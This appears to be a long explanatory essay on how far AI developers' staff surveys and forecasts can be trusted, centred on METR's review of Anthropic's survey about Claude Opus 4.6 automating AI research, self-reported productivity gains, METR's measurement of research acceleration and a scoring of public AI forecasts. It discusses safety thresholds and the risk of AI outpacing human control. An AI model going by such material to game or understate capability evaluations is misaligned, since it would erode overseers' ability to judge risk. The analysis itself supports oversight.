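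Staff may also have an incentive to understate what an existing model can do. For example, a developer may have promised to add expensive security, or delay a release, once a model can give serious help to someone building a weapon. Staff must then decide whether the model has reached that point, and answering "not yet" saves money and time. The people who answer may also have spent a year working towards the release.

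The strength of this incentive depends on what the company has promised. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic's latest safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. If crossing a threshold no longer forces a halt, staff have less reason to deny that a model has crossed it, although the remaining safeguards are still a burden. Mowshowitz also accepts that Anthropic has taken precautions at substantial cost to itself, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content aggressively. Those cases show that a company sometimes adopts safeguards despite the incentive to avoid them.

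Together, these incentives would reward a company for making modest claims about its current model and bold ones about the future. Anthropic's survey shows a similar pattern, but this is weak evidence of bias. The public, who had no safeguards to avoid, gave much the same answers about present abilities, and most of the surveyed staff don't decide which safeguards a model needs.

Publishing internal polls lets outsiders look for such biases, but the company chooses which polls to publish. If it runs four a year and releases only the most striking one, readers will get a distorted picture even if every answer is sincere. Anyone who asks AI developers to publish their polls should therefore ask them to commit to publishing each one before they see the results, and to state how many staff received it and how many answered.

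## How reliable are staff surveys about what a model can do now?

Anthropic's staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI can do today, which may be a reason to trust staff about the present. Staff answers about current models matter sooner than forecasts for 2030, because a developer may use them to judge how dangerous its newest model is. In 2026 Anthropic asked staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague and how much more productive its models made them. METR, the evaluation organisation behind the chart of task lengths, examined the answers to both questions.

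### Sixteen people and Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. One risk was that a model might automate AI research and make Anthropic's models much more powerful before anyone had learned to control them. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of the relevant skills, meaning it scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show the limits of its abilities. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

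The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff were to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model take actions and work through long tasks. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this is what happened next:

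1. Eleven people answered "unlikely" and five gave other answers.
2. Anthropic contacted those five. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
3. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".
4. Anthropic wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

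METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have said that one person gave no direct answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the system card, the technical document it publishes with each model, but the short version is easier to repeat. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Benjamin Todd wrote that no one had thought Opus 4.6 could qualify, even with three months of work on its scaffolding.

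### What METR objected to

METR rated each objection by how much it threatened the report's conclusion. It called none critical but several significant, including the objection that the lowest answer covered too wide a range. Someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 0.5%, so sixteen people choosing it would still be compatible with a risk that few would call very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting staff enter any percentage.

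METR also thought the survey hinted at the answer Anthropic expected, though it rated this problem as minor. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter safeguards. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR didn't mind Anthropic stating the survey's purpose, but it suspected that this wording would lower the answers, and it recommended something more neutral.

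The follow-up is harder to judge. Asking people what they meant is good practice, and in the worked IDEA example Asha rightly changed her estimate because she had misread the question. But Anthropic followed up only the answers that implied more risk. Suppose three of the sixteen had imagined too easy a threshold and three too hard a one. Contacting only those with high answers would correct the first three but not the others, so the number of worrying answers could only fall. People may also find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a direct message than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly, and rated this objection as minor too.

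METR considers the small sample of 16 another minor issue. If Anthropic had picked 16 researchers at random and none had thought the threshold had been met, up to about 17% of all its researchers could still have thought so, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if nobody in the sample had used the model for long. METR therefore asked Anthropic to report what access the participants had and for how many days or weeks.

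METR had more serious doubts about calibration. It was sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, and especially that people who have barely used a model can judge the most it could do. The survey was supposed to measure a current model, but the question about three months of better tools required a short-range forecast.

Even a perfect survey would have faced two other significant objections. First, a model could speed up AI research enormously without replacing the researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons-related biology, without arguing that AI research would be automated first. METR suggested also tracking other signs of acceleration, such as how efficient the company's algorithms were becoming and its research spending.

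### Why METR agreed with the conclusion

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also privately shown METR examples of the model's mistakes.

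METR published its review on 8 May 2026, about three months after the survey, when the period covered by the staff's forecasts had roughly ended. Staff who answered "unlikely" seem to have been right. That doesn't make the survey a good instrument, because staff might also have answered "unlikely" for a model with a 40% chance of qualifying.

Staff gave less reassuring answers about the next model, Claude Mythos. Todd reports that four of them gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic said it suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed them further with the staff. It may well have been right, since people misread thresholds. But a company that expects discussion to lower the answers should take particular care to question the low answers as closely as the high ones.

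METR wasn't fully independent in this review because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and removed nothing from the text. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review.

### Developers who felt faster

METR's doubts about self-assessment come partly from its own experiment. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 open-source software developers and decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by about 20%. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take roughly 120 minutes with it, but the developer would think it had taken roughly 80.

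The slowdown result is out of date because the developers were using AI from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with it. The finding that they misjudged AI's effect on their own work may stay relevant for longer, but it rests on little data. METR knows of no other study that compared people's own estimates with an experimental measurement of the same people on the same outcome. The trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them, but its 40-point gap is not a valid correction for what Anthropic's staff report in late 2026.

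METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but a trial needs developers to do some of their work without AI, and Kwa says their preference for using it had become strong enough to rule out such a trial. The developers who gain most from AI have the most reason not to take part, so the measured benefit would probably be too small. In February 2026 METR announced that it was changing the design. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes its explanation that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up than a year earlier, but that these selection effects made the new data very weak evidence of how much more.

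A refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it helps, but not a measurement, because people may also refuse to give up a tool that makes the work more pleasant.

### Speed is not value

METR turned to a survey, which is cheaper than a trial and doesn't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and managers, how much AI had changed their work. It asked about speed and value separately because the two can differ a lot.

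Suppose Carla, one of the software testers, investigates ten failed tests in an ordinary week. With AI, she investigates ten in a week and also builds a dashboard that would have taken her two weeks by hand. All of this would have taken three weeks without AI, so she can truthfully say that she is three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth as much to her team as two investigated failures, her week's work is only 1.2 times as valuable as before.

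The survey's results differed in the same direction. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure is higher than METR's trial from around that time would suggest, although the people and questions were different.

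METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favours the view that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work in which AI adds less. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody measured what the staff produced.

METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more of the value questions. It found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two more gave descriptions that didn't fit what METR knew of AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in output than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

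Most respondents' answers were fairly consistent with one another, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 for poor quality. But consistent answers can all be too high. The sample also probably favours enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR paid around 70% of respondents. It advises AI companies to ask about value, to survey enough people, and to put the question to managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains with less bias than the workers themselves. (A later section covers how to record such answers.)

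### From a faster researcher to a faster company

Anthropic's own polls have produced much larger numbers, and the numbers have risen quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Self-reported productivity, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) |
| March | Mythos Preview | about 4 times |
| A few months before October | Mythos 5 | about 6 times |
| October | Most capable internal model | about 12 times |

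The February poll had fewer than 20 respondents and the March poll had 130, so part of the first increase could come from differences in who answered. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question from the March poll and how long people spent answering it. Without the wording, outsiders can't tell whether staff were thinking of speed, as in Carla's threefold answer, or of value.

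Kwa tried to estimate the gain without asking anybody's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa treats research as a combination of code and other work, in which

increase in research output = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the result is a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code is easier or harder to substitute for other work.

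Kwa's estimate is more sensitive to what the code is worth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Developers in METR's early trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, brings Kwa's estimate down to around 2. Researchers may also be writing code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa still thinks the gain is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but some colleagues at METR disagree.

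If a company's researchers each produce 2.8 times as much, the company progresses less than 2.8 times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the company's pace rises with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, the company would progress 1.8 times as fast, and to double its pace, each researcher would need to produce about 3.5 times as much.

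Under the same formula, the fourfold gain in the March poll would imply that the company was moving 2.1 times as fast. But in April Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. Either Anthropic didn't fully accept its staff's number, or it thought that individual gains speed up the company even less than Greenblatt's formula suggests.

### METR goes inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The investigators had benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, records of computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff.

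The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that it is an average for people using Anthropic's most capable internal model, who may well have the most to gain from it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers, and because one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Even if every researcher had become 12 times as productive, the company would move only 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula.

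METR gave more weight to an index in which Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, but METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

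After considering all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

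The index also can't show what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain that share was.

Staff were right that AI was speeding up their work considerably, so the polls had some value. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Ignoring the staff reports altogether could have led to an estimate that was too low. But the polls were poor evidence of the size of the effect, and a jump from 6 to 12 doesn't show that research sped up by anything like that much.

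### What outsiders can check

METR's estimate is also a judgement, and its investigators did not all agree on it. In a German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that considerable uncertainty and disagreement remained within the team. Most people on the project had come to think that the pace had roughly doubled, but "most" leaves unclear how many disagreed and in which direction.

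Readers can't easily settle the disagreement for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious for anyone worried about the pace of AI, but it applies less obviously to a summary of how staff answered a survey,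 which needn't reveal any research methods.

The redactions also limit what outsiders can learn about Anthropic's second risk report, which it published in August 2026. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic seemed less confident in that rating than before because its best tests had saturated.

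METR read the public version, a private version and other unpublished data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so the public doesn't know the size of the understatement. The private version may not have contained a higher number, since METR was comparing the public text with everything it had seen. "Not yet twice as fast" in August and "about twice as fast" in October could also both be true if the pace was still rising.

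The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed it. In April, Anthropic's yardstick was a sustained doubling attributable to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it 1.8 times, just short of that yardstick. If AI accounts for 90% of a slightly larger increase, the company would meet or exceed it. Asking staff how productive they feel won't settle a difference that small. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

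## Whose AI forecasts have proved accurate?

Nobody can yet score the forecasts that Anthropic's staff made in August 2026, because the earliest comes due in 2027. Other people have been forecasting AI for years, and enough of their questions have resolved to allow a comparison. Most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, while company leaders mostly expected it to improve faster than it did.

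### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Four AI results surprised both groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

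| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists did better on AI, although they also gave each result less than a 50% chance. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. A sample of the educated public did far worse than either group.

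Individual participants forecast no more accurately than two rules that need no expertise, which are to assume that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

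### Forecasts made since late 2024

Later forecasts come from a wider range of people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the answers that AI researchers gave in December 2024. At about the same time, the online publication AI Digest asked its readers how far AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

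The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, puts the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists, 57 worked in industry and 97 worked at think tanks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, instead published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by all these kinds of people, including his own forecasts as a member of the panel.

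Here are some of the forecasts beside the outcomes. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

| Question | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers, median | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
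| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers, median | 88% | 80.9% |
| METR's task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Panel medians: experts, superforecasters, public | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers, median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
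| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI Impacts respondents, median | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Most of the errors were underestimates, but the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Epoch AI couldn't fully explain why. Flaws in the benchmark's problems probably weren't the reason, since one model or another had solved 87% of them.

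The AI Digest's readers were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Todd answered in August 2025, months after them, and expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than they had expected for the end of 2025. He says he was still more optimistic than most of the panel. He gives two reasons for his error. He put his forecasts halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one since 2024, and he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although on a steadily doubling trend it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

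The same AI Digest readers greatly underestimated revenue, partly because the form gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many readers expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

The METR question remains open until the end of December, but the answer can only go up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR published the figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, though Todd dates the result to April. Most of the rise that the experts expected by December had therefore happened within three weeks of the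 survey opening. Todd forecast 6 hours, which may prove closer.

The largest miss was in mathematics. The researchers' median date for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, a few famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 28 years too late. Todd gave a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

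Researchers had previously underestimated the pace of AI progress. According to a comment on Todd's earlier article *The case for AGI by 2030*, in 2023 they expected AI to manage simple Python programming in 2025, though it could probably already do so in 2023. If that is right, some of them misjudged AI's existing abilities as well as its future progress.

### Were company leaders only slightly too fast?

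Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18 months.

"A little" is used loosely here. At the upper end, the event takes three times as long as the leader predicted. For a six-month forecast, that means a delay of a year, which few people would mind. If the same ratio held for a five-year forecast, the delay could be ten years. Nobody knows whether it holds, because the dates in the leaders' longer forecasts haven't arrived yet.

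Todd also chose which forecasts to compare, and he graded his own. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow. He is frank about the misses, and they fit his argument that nearly everybody was too slow. Someone else might have picked different forecasts and reached a different ranking.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by the AI Forecast Ledger, collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked only one as correct, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's about computer code.

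Five forecasts are too few to establish anyone's accuracy, and people who select attention-grabbing predictions will find many bad ones. Todd's conclusion and the ledger's are easier to reconcile than they look, partly because they use different scoring rules. If a leader predicts an event within six months and it takes 12, the forecast is nearly right under Todd's rule but a miss in the ledger.

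### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He added that it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the forecast about a month after its deadline. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for a later date. Whether the forecast was accurate depends on whose code one counts, which code one includes, and what date one uses.

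| Whose code, and which | When | Share written by AI | Had the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minority of Anthropic's teams, code merged into shared projects | October 2025 | About 90% | Yes, for those teams |
| All of Anthropic, merged code | October 2025 | About 50% | No |
| All of Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | October 2025 | Nearer 90% than 50% | Perhaps nearly |
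| All of Anthropic, production code | Second quarter of 2026 | Over 80% | Not clearly, even then |
| All of Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | Second quarter of 2026 | Over 90%, by the leadership's estimate | Yes, but late |

The October 2025 figures are Redwood Research's estimates, based partly on private conversations with staff. Judging Amodei's forecast by them is charitable, because he didn't limit it to Anthropic. If he meant all professional programmers, he was much further off.

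Amodei has judged the forecast more favourably, telling Salesforce head Marc Benioff in an interview that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the stronger claim. Redwood Research thinks Amodei should have corrected it, and notes that he had an incentive to look right and to make progress look fast.

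Redwood Research guessed that Amodei's forecast, on a reasonable reading, would come true after nine to 15 months. In the second quarter of 2026, roughly 13 to 15 months after he spoke, the share of production code was still described only as "more than 80 percent", so even this sceptical estimate may have been slightly early. Many people at the time doubted both the direction and the date of his forecast. I think he was right about the direction but wrong about the date.

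Amodei's forecast still can't be scored, because he gave no probability. Redwood Research suggests treating "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, which would imply a chance of around 65% within six months. A forecaster who said 65% should lose far fewer points for this miss than one who said 95%. We can't tell which Amodei meant, and he may not have had a number in mind.

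Other remarks by leaders are even harder to score. Fortune quotes Altman saying he can "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future", but the remark gives no date or probability. In 2023 Amodei said that a model that seems like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation "could happen in two or three years". Many people would now call this a good forecast, but "could" allows for almost any probability, so almost no outcome would have proved him wrong.

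Written questions can also resolve in ways that surprise people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Someone who had expected governments to act soon might find this unfair, but everybody could read the rule beforehand.

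The leaders' most important forecast for anyone planning for advanced AI is still open, so a record of their accuracy that stops in late 2026 leaves it out. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's written advice to the American government in March 2025, which was to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic's definition includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

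A chief executive's forecasting record is weak evidence about the engineers, who rarely publish forecasts of their own. It suggests that people inside AI companies may expect advances slightly too early, but we can't use it to estimate how strong that tendency is among the 1,334 staff in Anthropic's poll.

### How close was AI 2027?

*AI 2027* puts more in writing than most leaders do, and its writers have checked the scenario against events several times. They measure the pace of progress. If something the scenario predicts after 12 months takes 16, progress is running at 75% of the scenario's pace.

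In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the increase may be due to their removal of old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was for SWE-bench Verified, on which the scenario had predicted a gain of 13 percentage points and the actual gain was 2.5. Dropping stale predictions is reasonable, but the estimates before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

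The scenario did worse on politics and public opinion. Its largest numerical error was overestimating public attention to AI, a mistake the AI Digest's readers also made. Those readers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The scenario's authors also concede that, as far as they knew, China had not brought its AI projects together under the state by mid-2026.

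The scenario is a slightly unfair test of its authors, because they wrote it around the year they considered most likely and their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median has since moved in both directions. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted him as saying that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. His median was then late 2029 for the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027.

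In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment of Anthropic, that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. On this measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up a chance of under 4%. If METR's uncertain estimate is right, these forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, even though they are famous for expecting it to be fast.

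A newspaper judging the same *AI 2027* scenario would have called it too fast in January and, by this measure, too slow in November.

### Many questions, one speed-up

Most of the AI questions in these exercises resolved as they did because AI improved faster after 2024 than it had before. A forecaster who didn't expect this was likely to be wrong about mathematics, task lengths and revenue together, so the number of questions each forecaster got right is weak evidence of who forecasts best.

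The strength of the evidence from the four surprises in the 2022 tournament depends heavily on whether they were independent. If they were, we could multiply each group's four probabilities to get the chance it gave to all four results, which is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the specialists. The specialists would have considered what happened about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters did, which would be powerful evidence that they understood AI better.

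Suppose instead that one speed-up brought about all four results, so that whenever AI wins Olympiad gold it also gets the other scores. The chance of all four is then the chance of the gold medal, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the specialists at 8.6%. The specialists' advantage falls from a factor of 65 to less than four. The true figure is somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows where. As with forecasters in a crowd, ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent ones.

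When the outcomes of several questions share a cause, people can also score well even if they would have made the same forecasts whatever the evidence. Suppose Asha, one of the software testers, expects every new technology to spread quickly, and Ben expects every one to disappoint. If AI takes over most of the company's tickets, Asha will beat Ben on every related question, though she may know no more about AI than he does.

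The tournament offers a rough check on this, because it also asked about climate technology, which progressed more slowly than people expected.

| Outcome in 2024 | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

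Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The pattern would fit a tendency for experts to be optimistic about their own subject, although the two groups of specialists were different and two climate questions are weak evidence. If AI progress stalled for two years, the AI specialists might look like poor forecasters.

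Bold forecasts have not always proved accurate, even during this period of rapid AI progress. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

### From next year's benchmarks to the 2030s

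The evidence gives little support for relying on whoever has been most accurate so far to predict when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Among the AI Digest's readers, those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected this to happen later.

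This makes sense if people disagree about what benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects a wait of several decades. Two people like them could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether a model with those scores is close to replacing a human worker. Their forecasts of the scores would then be equally accurate, and we would learn nothing from that about which of them was right about replacing workers.

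Groups also learn from their mistakes. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. An organiser who moved superforecasters' dates earlier because of how they did in 2022 might be correcting an error that the superforecasters have already corrected.

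## How should a developer record its staff's forecasts?

In May 2026 Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at "60%+", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability, which makes it easier to check than most remarks by AI executives, but it would still be hard to score. "60%+" could mean 60% or 95%. If no model does it by then, a forecast of 60% would get a Brier score of 0.72 and a forecast of 95% would get 1.81. "Fully" is also unclear, since a person might still approve the budget or choose the data. Readers also can't tell what Clark thought before he discussed the subject with colleagues. A one-page form filled in at the time would have settled these three points.

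### What goes in the record

The record starts with the exact question, the data that will be used to settle it, and the name of the person who will settle it. A company can base questions on things it already measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic rates the first on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. These measure the present, but they would make good forecasting questions, such as "What percentage of Anthropic's AI R&D work will Claude lead in December 2027, on the same scale?"

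Anthropic expects these numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down. Someone who thinks a slowdown is likely might give a low figure while expecting AI to be very capable. The developer has to specify in the question whether forecasters should allow for a slowdown.

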